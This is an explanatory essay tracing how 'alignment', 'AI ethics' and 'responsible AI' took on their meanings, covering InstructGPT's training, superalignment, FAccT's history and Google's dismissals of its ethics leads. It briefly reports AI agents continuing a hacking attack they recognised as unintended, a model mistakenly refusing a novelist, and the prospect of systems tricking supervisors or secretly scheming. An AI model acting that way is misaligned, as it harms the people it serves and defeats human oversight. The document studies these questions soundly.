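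The choice of definition affected research priorities. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, objected that Christiano's definition excluded urgent problems from "alignment", such as defending people's values against manipulation by other AIs, and made them look less important. Christiano had written that the excluded problems were much less urgent, but he now regretted saying so and agreed that it was bad to use "a definitional move" to set priorities. He still wanted a separate word for the problem he had defined.

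"Alignment" soon appeared in the names of institutions. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* lists Christiano's renamed blog, a newsletter that Rohin Shah started in April 2018, the Alignment Forum in July 2018, and later an alignment team at OpenAI. *Timeline of AI safety* adds the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded around 2021 after leaving OpenAI. But the person who started the *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* thread had heard a preference for the term only from people around LessWrong, who used it to separate existential risk from the ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to include.

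### GPT-3 and the training that followed

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a language model trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. In his 2026 post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that someone who typed a list of English fruits with their French names, and stopped after "Apple", could expect GPT-3 to supply "Pomme". It could translate, but it would not reliably do so on request. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories.

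Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps:

1. *Demonstrations.* The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts.
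2. *Comparisons.* For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If a contractor preferred response y₁ to response y₂, training reduced the quantity −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The quantity is small when the preferred response has a much higher score.
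3. *Reinforcement learning.* The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and the training adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. From each score the researchers subtracted β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the probability that the new model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability that the model from step 1 gave to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. This discouraged the new model from chasing high scores with text very unlike what the contractors had demonstrated.

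The researchers called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its largest version to GPT-3 in about 85 percent of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. On tasks limited to information in a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

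### What "aligned" meant in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues, whose paper was a project of OpenAI's alignment team and included Christiano as a co-author, presented this as alignment research. They wrote that the definition of alignment had long been "vague and confusing". They wanted a model to act as its user intends, and they included unstated intentions, such as that it not be biased or toxic. In practice they counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless.

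The main measure was how often contractors preferred a model's responses, so "aligned" now described behaviour. Christiano's definition had been about motives, which are hard to measure. For example, the researchers could not tell what a model believed, so they tested whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest. A model that ignored one of a user's two requirements lost points, although under Christiano's definition it might have been incompetent rather than misaligned. This kind of evaluation did not require the theoretical understanding that MIRI had demanded.

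The new usage was attractive because it let Ouyang and colleagues point to customers and measured improvements. They described earlier alignment research, including work by MIRI's Soares, as "rather abstract". Their reinforcement learning had used less than 2 percent of the computing power that went into GPT-3, and they argued that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), published on 27 January, announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default for its customers. This was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product, and the announcement ended by saying the team was hiring. *Fortune* covered the announcement the same day in Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022), which explained the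 problem as making an AI system do what humans want.

Krueger recalls that when the word "alignment" was introduced, most AI researchers were not thinking about the problem, and many doubted it was real or thought it silly to talk about a machine's goals. After GPT-3, he writes, technical problems once dismissed as nonsense became central to AI "almost overnight". Researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. Krueger distinguishes this from getting them to *want* to do it, because a model can also fail through lack of ability.

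Ouyang and colleagues claimed to have aligned their model with the preferences of particular people, not with human values in general. The model reflected the preferences of their contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia and agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. It also reflected the researchers' instructions to the contractors and the kinds of prompts that customers sent.

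### Is a model that refuses a request aligned?

Suppose a user asks a company's model to write an email that impersonates a bank and tricks the reader into revealing a password. The model understands the request and refuses.

The refusal is probably aligned by Russell's standard, since fraud conflicts with values that most people hold. Soares and Fallenstein's definition applies only to models smarter than humans, and even then a single refusal would be little evidence of whether the model reliably pursued beneficial goals. Under Christiano's definition, the answer depends on who H is. If H is the user, the model is unaligned because it is not trying to do what H wants. If H is the company, and the company wants its model to refuse such requests, the refusal is aligned.

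During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first, which favours writing the email, but in their final evaluations they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which favours refusing. InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even when that could cause harm, and they thought this might be its greatest limitation. OpenAI acknowledged that a model trained to follow instructions might be easier to misuse, and said that models would have to learn to refuse some instructions.

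In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Hu (2026) distinguishes between what a user intends, what the user prefers, what is in the user's interest and what is morally right. The refusal goes against the user's intentions and preferences. It is morally right, and it may also be in the user's interest if it keeps the user out of prison. Hu points out that the first three categories consider only the user. Korinek and Balwit make a similar distinction between direct alignment, with the operator's goals, and social alignment, with society's goals.

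Suppose a novelist asks for the same email for a crime story, and the model refuses because it mistakes her for a criminal. If H is the company, Christiano would consider the model aligned but mistaken. A contractor rating helpfulness would probably give the refusal a low rating. So when a company describes its model as "aligned", people still don't know which requests the model will refuse, or whose interests the refusals serve.

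### Superalignment

Ouyang and colleagues admitted that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. In July 2023 OpenAI gave those problems a new name when it announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the team behind InstructGPT. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

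There was a good technical reason to separate this work. Human feedback depends on people being able to judge a model's responses, which they may be unable to do if the system is much more capable than they are. Krueger adds that such a system might trick its supervisors, or might work quite differently from today's models if other AIs had designed it. The team planned to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one and use it to do much of the alignment research.

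In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weak model stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, which were often wrong. On language tasks GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, though usually not as well as when it was trained on correct labels. The experiment used existing models to study the question that had worried people in 2014, which was how humans could control an AI more capable than themselves.

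Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic, another AI company, to continue the same kind of research.

The term "superalignment" needed its prefix only because "alignment" no longer meant superintelligence by default. The new name came with a promise of resources, as one would expect of boundary-work, but it did not exclude anyone who had worked on InstructGPT. Leike had led both efforts and apparently saw them as parts of one programme.

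### What researchers mean by the word now

In July 2026 a literature review looked at how researchers in language technology use "alignment". Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, began with 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and 2025. They filtered these by keyword and topic until 790 remained, and annotators judged that 497 of them were about alignment. They kept the 281 that dealt with text and had a "sociotechnical" focus, meaning a concern with how AI should behave in society. A program then grouped the papers by the words in their abstracts, which gave these counts:

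| What the papers treat as alignment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Fitting models to people's recorded preferences | 75 |
| Agreement with values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring or reducing bias | 45 |
| Safety, mainly resisting harmful requests | 32 |
| Fitting a particular user or context | 25 |
| Carrying behaviour over to other languages | 21 |
| Accuracy and consistency in conversation | 17 |

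The largest group uses methods like those behind InstructGPT. None of the groups is about superintelligence, but this is limited evidence because Dönmez and Falenska searched a single archive of language-technology papers and left out alignment research without a social focus. Their annotators also labelled by hand what each paper was trying to align. The most common label was "underspecified", used when the abstract did not make the target clear. Dönmez and Falenska advise researchers who have measured only preferences to avoid the term "human values" unless they can justify it.

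People who worry about superintelligence also disagree about what "alignment" means. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, by Roko, distinguishes "aimability", getting an AI to do what its owner intends, from "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. Roko polled Twitter users, who split about evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant, though such polls cannot show how common each meaning is among researchers. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working at OpenAI, described alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" and said it was not about loving humanity. A contributor to *Don't call it AI alignment* would keep the word for technical work and use "AGI existential safety" for the wider aim of surviving the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

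The older meaning also survives. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes MIRI calling for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. He also cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. METR called it a "misalignment incident" because AI agents had recognised that the attack was outside what people intended and carried on. This use of the word is close to Christiano's. Großmann warns against a looser usage, in which any harmful outcome counts as misalignment, because people can nearly always say afterwards that they didn't intend the harm.

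### Why Krueger thinks the ambiguity is dangerous

Krueger objects that the different meanings of "alignment" all tend to make the situation seem better than it is. Developers who call a model aligned usually mean that it seems aligned to them. Showing that it is trustworthy is a separate problem, which Krueger calls the assurance problem and considers unsolved. Soares and Fallenstein had included this in the task in 2014, when they asked for a theoretical understanding as well as good behaviour.

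He objects that simply calling a model "aligned" hides a difficulty, since no model is perfectly aligned and nobody knows how much alignment is enough. He also complains that the word is used for both tools and agents, so success with a tool can sound like success with an agent. A tool that translates when asked needs only to do what its user intends, but an agent that acts on its own initiative needs a much better grasp of its user's values, especially if the user cannot take back control.

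He also objects to assuming that today's methods will work on superintelligence, and to treating the technical problem as the whole problem. AIs that did exactly what companies wanted could still serve profit at the expense of people. Safety engineers make the related point that a system can do what its users intend and still be unsafe.

Krueger does not count how often readers draw these false conclusions, and some writers who use the word have been careful to prevent them. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, wrote that their models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". Krueger's argument is strongest when writers omit such qualifications, as can easily happen when a company describes its product in a sentence.

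### New technology or boundary-work?

Much of the change has a simple technical explanation. GPT-3 made it obvious that a model could have an ability and still not use it when asked. OpenAI described its training method as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Christiano and others had developed that method, learning from human feedback, years earlier on simulated robots and Atari games, and several proposals for aligning superhuman systems relied on it. The alignment team was applying its own method to the first suitable product, so it had no need to borrow the word "alignment" for prestige, and the word had little prestige outside the alignment community.

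But similar technical work was not always called alignment. In 2021, other researchers were also training language models to follow instructions. Google's FLAN project, whose model Ouyang and colleagues compared with InstructGPT, presented its result as "zero-shot" learning, which means doing a task without being shown examples. FLAN learned from existing academic datasets and InstructGPT from people's preferences, but the two projects had a similar practical aim, and only OpenAI's was presented mainly as alignment. Ouyang and colleagues drew a boundary in a footnote, where they wrote that companies often fine-tune models on human data, but to improve performance on a specific task rather than to advance the alignment of general-purpose models.

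This distinction rests on the researchers' purpose, so a reader could not always tell from the training alone whether it was alignment. It let OpenAI's team count product work as progress on a much larger problem, which helped with recruitment and publicity. The team also had a sincere reason to do so, because they expected to use the method on more capable systems later. There is no record of anyone choosing the label to gain respectability.

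The clearest sign of boundary-work came later, from a researcher described in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* who did alignment but not "that crazy safety stuff". The researcher was using the word "alignment" to keep a distance from the community that had adopted it. One conversation cannot show how common this attitude is, but before InstructGPT "alignment" would have been a strange word to choose for that purpose.

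## "AI ethics" and the conferences that defined it

"AI ethics" took shape at conferences, while "alignment" spread through forum posts and company papers. The best known of these conferences is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in 2019. Journalists call it an AI ethics conference, although "ethics" has never been in its name. Each year its organisers publish a call for papers listing the work they will consider, so the calls show whom they wanted to include and when.

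### From FAT/ML to FAccT

FAccT began as "FAT/ML", a workshop at the 2014 NeurIPS conference. The workshop's abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, responded to a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year. The review had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and had called for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination".

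Most of the organisers' questions were ones a computer scientist might answer with a proof or a program. They asked how a classifier, a program that sorts people or things into categories, could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and which mathematical properties count as fairness. They also asked whether a classifier's predictions would still work once the public knew what they depended on.

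*Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces the workshop through several machine-learning meetings to 2018, when a separate conference called FAT* began. The asterisk, which programmers use to stand for anything, replaced "ML". According to FAccT's press release, the first meeting, at New York University's law school, aimed to bring technical researchers together with scholars from law, policy and the social sciences. About 450 people attended. The two best-paper prizes went to a mathematical analysis of how much accuracy a classifier loses by being fair and a study of software for screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

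The organisers of FAT* then expanded its coverage of disciplines outside computer science. In the first call, they grouped law, policy and social science as one of six topics. The 2019 conference had eight tracks, including one for empirical studies and one for "Law, Policy, and Humanistic/Critical Analysis", and the organisers advertised it to historians of computing. For 2020, computer science was one of five tracks, alongside law, social sciences and humanities, practice, and education.

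Ganesh (2019), a committee member for the social sciences and humanities track at FAT*, told a researchers' mailing list that the conference was responding to scholars who thought fairness needed "more than just a computational tweak". Ganesh admitted that people in those disciplines might look at earlier papers and feel the conference was not for them. The track's call invited them to "critically interrogate" the field's existing research and named social justice as an aim.

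The 2020 FAT* conference also introduced CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness, and Transparency), a programme open to activists, journalists and artists as well as academics. The organisers asked what the field could learn from critics who pointed to "power structures, exploitation, marginalization". But they excluded position papers from the main programme that year, although the conference had invited them in 2018, so scholars who wrote their critiques as essays had to present them some other way.

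The organisers announced in 2019 that they would replace the name "FAT*", and they adopted "FAccT" in January 2020 after a year of consultation. The conference's stated reason is "greater inclusion", presumably because the old acronym spelled a word that people use as an insult. The new acronym stands for the same three nouns. The important changes to the conference's calls came before the new name, so its turn towards social science began earlier and had a different cause.

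The research did change, at least by the conference's own classification. FAccT (2026) counted the papers in that year's programme by the main focus their authors had chosen:

| Main focus | Papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 |
| Power and practice | 40 |
| System development and deployment | 32 |
| Law and policy | 30 |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 |

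Building and deploying systems, the category closest to the "novel computational solutions" the 2014 organisers wanted, accounts for about a tenth of the total. The categories have changed too often to show a year-by-year trend. An evaluation paper may also be highly technical.

### What the conferences left out

The organisers described their approach as a "big tent", but it had limits. The strategic plan that FAccT (2019) adopted requires research problems to be "realistic over the near-term". It excludes work that does not engage deeply with the social side of a problem and work on "purely hypothetical" problems. The first restriction also applies to some fairness research. The second would have excluded most research on superintelligence, though the plan never mentions AI safety.

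This was boundary-work in writing, and the organisers promised to move the boundary only "very explicitly and with great care". By October 2024 the programme chairs were using broader language. FAccT (2024) cited the same plan and promised to support research in "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing". The chairs may have wanted to attract safety researchers. Another possible explanation is that the technology had changed. Problems with capable, general-purpose AI were hypothetical in 2019, but by 2024 millions of people were using such systems, so the old rule could admit work that it would once have excluded.

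Members have also debated the boundary among themselves. At the 2025 conference, Dudy and colleagues asked a small group to complete sentences such as "FAccT is…" and "FAccT is not…", then put the results to an online vote. The 128 voters equalled about 6.5 percent of the membership of the conference's main chat channel, and Dudy and colleagues caution that they cannot tell how representative these voters were.

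The other main venue, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), does have "ethics" in its name. ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence founded it together, and it first met in New Orleans in February 2018, three weeks before FAT*. Its organisers accepted work that would have been hard to place under FAccT's plan. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, presented a paper there on the dangers of treating AI development as a race. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield published one comparing AI alignment to the problem of writing contracts that cannot cover every eventuality. At AIES, "ethics" could still include worries about advanced AI, as it had when Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about AI ethics in 2011.

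### How "ethics" lost standing

By then companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing many sets of ethical principles for AI. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 such documents in 2019. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and fairness or justice in 68, but the documents differed over what these principles meant and how to carry them out. A company could endorse fairness without deciding who would check its products or what would happen if they failed the check.

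Critics called this *ethics washing*, using the label "ethics" to gain credit for work that does little to make AI more ethical. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in 2019 about guidelines he had helped write for the European Commission. He had been responsible for "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he said industry-friendly members of the group had the phrase removed. Other critics thought companies promoted voluntary ethics to make regulation less likely.

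In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) complained that researchers had separated ethics from justice. Many of their colleagues already preferred "accountability", "justice" or "power" to "ethics". A company can call a hiring program ethical because it passes a statistical test, but these other words make it harder to avoid asking who chose the test and whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

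The new vocabulary also distinguished independent critics from company ethics teams when both called their work AI ethics, as Gieryn's account of boundary-work would predict. But "justice" and "power" were already ordinary terms in the social sciences, and the organisers had just invited social scientists in, so the vocabulary would have changed even if no company had published ethics principles.

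Some researchers thought the reaction went too far. At the 2020 conference, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti criticised "ethics bashing", meaning the dismissal of moral philosophy because companies had misused its name. The replacement words can be misused too, since any word that earns credit gives people a reason to use it without doing the work. Dudy and colleagues warn of "participation washing", where designers consult the public for show, and *Studying People to Study AI* cautions against "human-washing", the performative use of research with human subjects.

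### The dispute over company sponsors

Researchers who met to discuss the harms of technology companies' products also took money from those companies. Google, Facebook and foundations helped fund the 2018 conference. According to Young and colleagues, the 2019 sponsors included Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Twitter.

FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* explained that sponsorship kept the conference affordable for people from poorer institutions and countries. It acknowledged that a sponsor might gain legitimacy from the association, and set rules to limit sponsors' influence. Sponsors could not choose papers or speakers, and their money went into a general fund. In 2021 the top contribution, $75,000, bought a large logo, thanks from the stage, eight free registrations and contact details for attendees who agreed to share them.

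The rules did not cover how a sponsor treated its own researchers. In March 2021 the executive committee suspended Google's sponsorship, a little over a week after Google fired Margaret Mitchell and three months after it dismissed Timnit Gebru. The two had led Google's Ethical AI team together. Michael Ekstrand, a sponsorship co-chair, explained in VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* that the committee judges sponsors against the strategic plan, which includes the goal of being "not beholden to anyone". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another committee member, tweeted that the decision was in the community's best interests while the committee revised its policy. Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* describes the suspension as a protest against the firings, a stronger reason than either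 organiser gave.

In Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit*, a Google spokeswoman said that an internal review had found that Mitchell broke the company's code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents. The conference kept some ties to Google. DeepMind, which had the same parent company, stayed on the list of 2021 sponsors, and the other sponsorship co-chair that year was a Google employee.

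Young and colleagues thought the problem extended beyond one sponsor. Their main example was a paper at the 2021 conference on an audit of Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University carried out the audit, and Pymetrics paid for it and set its scope. They tested the software against an American guideline that no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and it passed. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, and the company later advertised its product as "independently audited".

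The auditors had disclosed all this in the paper and stated that Pymetrics had not altered their methods or results. The arrangement also gave them access to source code that the company would not normally show outsiders. Young and colleagues replied that disclosure doesn't make research independent, and doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They also argued that a narrow legal test was a poor measure of fairness. Hiding authors' names from reviewers, which is meant to prevent favouritism, may also have hidden the conflict of interest.

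Young and colleagues compared FAccT to medicine, where reviews of many drug trials have found that company-funded trials more often favour the company's product. Their own evidence is thinner, because they examined one paper closely and described how companies took part in running the conference, but did not compare funded papers with unfunded ones. They also cite *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a survey of 60 authors, reviewers and organisers in which one participant said that some questions are hard to ask inside a company. This is good evidence of unease within the community, but it can't show that sponsorship changed which papers the conference accepted.

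Some facts count against this view. In 2021 FAccT published a critical paper about language models by Gebru, Mitchell and others that Google had tried to suppress. Google's ethics team had also rented the space for a fair of activist publications held alongside the 2020 conference. Young and colleagues call this fair the most successful example of the conference featuring activists. They argue, however, that critical work lends credibility to company-friendly work when both appear in the same proceedings. That may be right, but by this reasoning their own paper, which FAccT published, would also help the sponsors. It is also hard to think of a conference programme that would be evidence against their claim.

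Companies contributed researchers as well as money. Microsoft advertised 17 papers at the 2022 conference and listed nine of its people on the steering committee. The organisers could refuse a company's donation much more easily than they could do without its researchers.

They tightened the rules in stages. For 2022 FAccT let the steering committee vote to decline a sponsor. The executive committee then commissioned Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, to recommend a longer-term policy; Solon Barocas was one of the nine people on Microsoft's list. That October FAccT (2023) changed its by-laws:

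- Organisers should aim to get no more than 20 percent of sponsorship money from any one sponsor.
- They must publish what each sponsor gave and received.
- A company employee cannot join the executive committee while another company employee is on it.
- Steering committee members must disclose their employers, funders and financial interests, as executive committee members already did.

Gieryn would call this protection of autonomy, but it went beyond rhetoric because the organisers accepted limits on their own fundraising and appointments.

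### How AI safety researchers published

AI safety researchers also began with workshops at larger conferences. The SafeAI workshop has met at the AAAI conference since 2019, and NeurIPS hosted a workshop on machine-learning safety in 2022. But these workshops did not grow into an established peer-reviewed conference comparable to FAccT. Much of the research appeared as preprints, which are papers posted online before review, or on LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum.

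Speed was the main reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". FAccT takes longer. Under its current schedule, papers submitted in early November 2026 will receive final decisions in March 2027, and authors will present them in June. A researcher who expects human-level AI within two years may not think the wait is worth it.

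In 2023, safety researchers outside universities gave Krueger less flattering reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

People without academic jobs could publish on forums and get detailed comments within days. But the forums have gatekeepers too. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer needs "significant trust" from existing members, usually earned by posting good work on LessWrong. A professional job in alignment does not automatically qualify someone. Admission therefore depends largely on members knowing the writer, unlike review at FAccT, where reviewers don't know who wrote the paper.

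Outsiders had less reason to read or trust the results. Researchers in language technology complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignored academic venues and rediscovered existing methods. Another group compared research on scheming, where an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language experiments of the 1970s, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. The group took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted stricter evidence for it.

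Peer review would not have solved all of this. Transformer also reports that overworked computer scientists increasingly hand their reviewing to chatbots, and that machine-learning researchers of every kind now rely on preprints. Avoiding conferences also did not free safety researchers from funders with a stake in their work. A former OpenAI employee described policy, legal and communications staff combing through papers before publication, and donors connected with effective altruism fund much of the work outside companies. One of the largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. FAccT's members could at least dispute its list of sponsors, which a committee had the power to change.

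### A conference with both words in its name

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by Stuart Russell, set out to bring the two communities together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, days before governments met there for the AI Action Summit, and its second in Paris a year later. *Studying People to Study AI* describes an audience from universities, companies, non-profits and government, with many more technical safety researchers than FAccT or AIES attract.

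That study recruited mainly from attendees of the 2026 meeting. It accepted anyone who considered their own work relevant to AI safety or ethics, partly to include people who felt excluded by narrow definitions of safety. Participants chose a research area instead of either label. Of the 93 who answered, 32 chose technical research, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative work, such as philosophy. About 71 percent worked in academia, and more than nine in ten were in North America or Europe. These figures do not describe attendance exactly, because the study also recruited through social media and sought out authors from underrepresented areas.

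The respondents had worked in the field for less than four and a half years on average, so a typical one arrived after FAccT and AIES were founded. Respondents across disciplines agreed that AI research needs more evidence about how AI affects people. But the technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than the others did, and they collaborated less often outside their discipline.

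## "Responsible AI" as a company label

While researchers at FAccT and AIES were building AI ethics as a field, the companies that employed many of them began calling similar work "responsible AI". Between 2020 and 2024, Google, Microsoft and Meta reorganised or closed several of the teams that did this work. They moved most of the staff into product groups or departments that already moderated online content.

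### From research policy to company offices

"Responsible AI" is related to an older term in European research policy, "responsible research and innovation". Officials developed this framework while planning Horizon 2020, the European Union's research-funding programme that began in 2014. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, traces the idea to technology assessment and to discussions about how to develop nanotechnology responsibly. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021) write in *An unfinished journey?* that it emerged from the European Commission about ten years earlier. Its supporters wanted the public to help decide the purpose of research early enough to change its direction.

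Companies borrowed the phrase "responsible innovation" from European policy. Google and Meta each had a team called Responsible Innovation, and Microsoft's ethicists published a "responsible innovation toolkit", but management still decided what to build. European policy was only one influence on the term "responsible AI". BRAID's *Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a study of the term's meanings and history, begins its account of responsibility in computing in the 1950s. It is unclear which company used "responsible AI" first.

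*Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues) finds that "responsible AI" overlaps considerably with "ethical AI", so a difference in subject does not explain why companies preferred the term. They more likely preferred it because it suits management. "Ethical AI" leads people to ask whose ethics the company means, whereas "responsible" describes people doing a job, which an executive can give to an office with written duties and a count of completed reviews. "Ethics" had also become risky for companies once critics accused them of ethics washing. This explanation is inferred from how companies organised the work, not from what their executives said about the word.

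The US Defense Department used the phrase in much the same way. In February 2020 it adopted five principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" meant that military personnel must use appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for the systems they develop and use. "Governable" meant, among other things, that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, made "responsible AI" the name of the whole effort. The principles concern how the armed forces build and use AI, so an AI weapon could comply with all five.

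### What a Microsoft product team has to do

Microsoft wrote its first Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and released a second version in June 2022. Microsoft (2022) explained that the law had not caught up with AI and that its product teams needed "concrete and actionable guidance". A team building an AI system must do the following:

1. *Assess the impact.* Early on, usually while defining the product, the team completes an Impact Assessment. For each intended use, it lists the people affected and how the system might benefit or harm them.
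2. *Get approval.* Reviewers chosen under the division's compliance process read the assessment. The team needs all the required approvals before development starts.
3. *Report sensitive uses.* The team must notify the Office of Responsible AI if the system could have serious effects on people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, among other things.
4. *Set release criteria.* The team writes down how well the system must perform. For fairness, it sets any minimum level that the system must reach for every demographic group and the largest acceptable difference between groups.
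5. *Test and disclose.* The team tests the system against these criteria and tells customers which groups it may serve less well.
6. *Repeat the review.* The team updates the assessment at least once a year, and before each new stage of release.

If a speech-recognition system makes more mistakes with one group's voices, the team must reconsider the training data and the algorithm, and record any justifiable reason for the remaining difference, such as background noise.

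Reviewers can stop a project before development by withholding approval. Their power over a finished product is less clear, because the Standard's accountability rules give nobody an explicit veto over its launch. Missing the criteria for human oversight, for example, does not automatically stop a launch. The team must consult the reviewers and write a plan for managing the problem until the team can fix it, and for a sensitive use it must also consult the Office of Responsible AI.

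Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a sensitive case involving face recognition. The proposed uses were checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up prison check-in and identifying prisoners as they moved around. An employee submitted all three through a central intake tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who guides colleagues through the process, gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the team involved, and looked for guidance from earlier cases. If there is no such guidance or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of Aether, an internal committee.

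Microsoft does refuse some requests. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said it had declined to supply face recognition for a Californian police force's cars and body cameras but had agreed to supply it to a prison. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. These totals measure the reviewers' workload but not how often they blocked a use.

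### Google dismisses the leaders of its Ethical AI team

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with colleagues criticising large language models. Google's managers told her to retract it or remove the Google employees' names. She left in early December, and she and the company gave different accounts of how she left.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed an email from Gebru and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Dean wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks. He objected that the paper ignored research on making large models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru demanded to know everyone he had consulted and exactly what they had said, and offered to leave if Google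 refused. He said Google had accepted her resignation.

Gebru had written to colleagues a few days earlier. In her account, she told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and later sent it to more than 30 researchers. A senior manager then ordered her to retract it within about a week, and she could hear the criticisms only if her own manager read them to her from a confidential document. She denied resigning. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she returned. An open letter quoted in ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'* called her departure "a retaliatory firing" and accused Google of "research censorship".

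Drafts often omit relevant research, and authors can usually correct this, so it is a weak reason to order a retraction without discussion, especially as FAccT went on to publish the paper. But the dispute was about more than the paper. Gebru's email also criticised Google's record on hiring women and urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, and Google reportedly cited the email as conduct unfit for a manager.

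Both emails contain the phrase "responsible AI". Dean used it to assure staff that the company cared about such research. Gebru put it in quotation marks and wrote that silencing people in that context added "so much salt to the wounds".

Mitchell publicly supported Gebru and used software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against her. Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, accusing her of removing confidential files. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Mitchell's union had earlier expressed concern that Google was retaliating against her. Google and the union may have been describing the same search, Google as a security breach and the union as activism.

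The day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put the Ethical AI team and its other fairness researchers under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in a new unit called the Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise. In a video quoted by Fortune (2021), Croak spoke of conflict in the field and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" She wanted researchers to discuss such questions more diplomatically. Croak reported to Dean, who had defended the decision on Gebru's paper. NDTV reported that Google also promised to clarify how it approved papers for publication.

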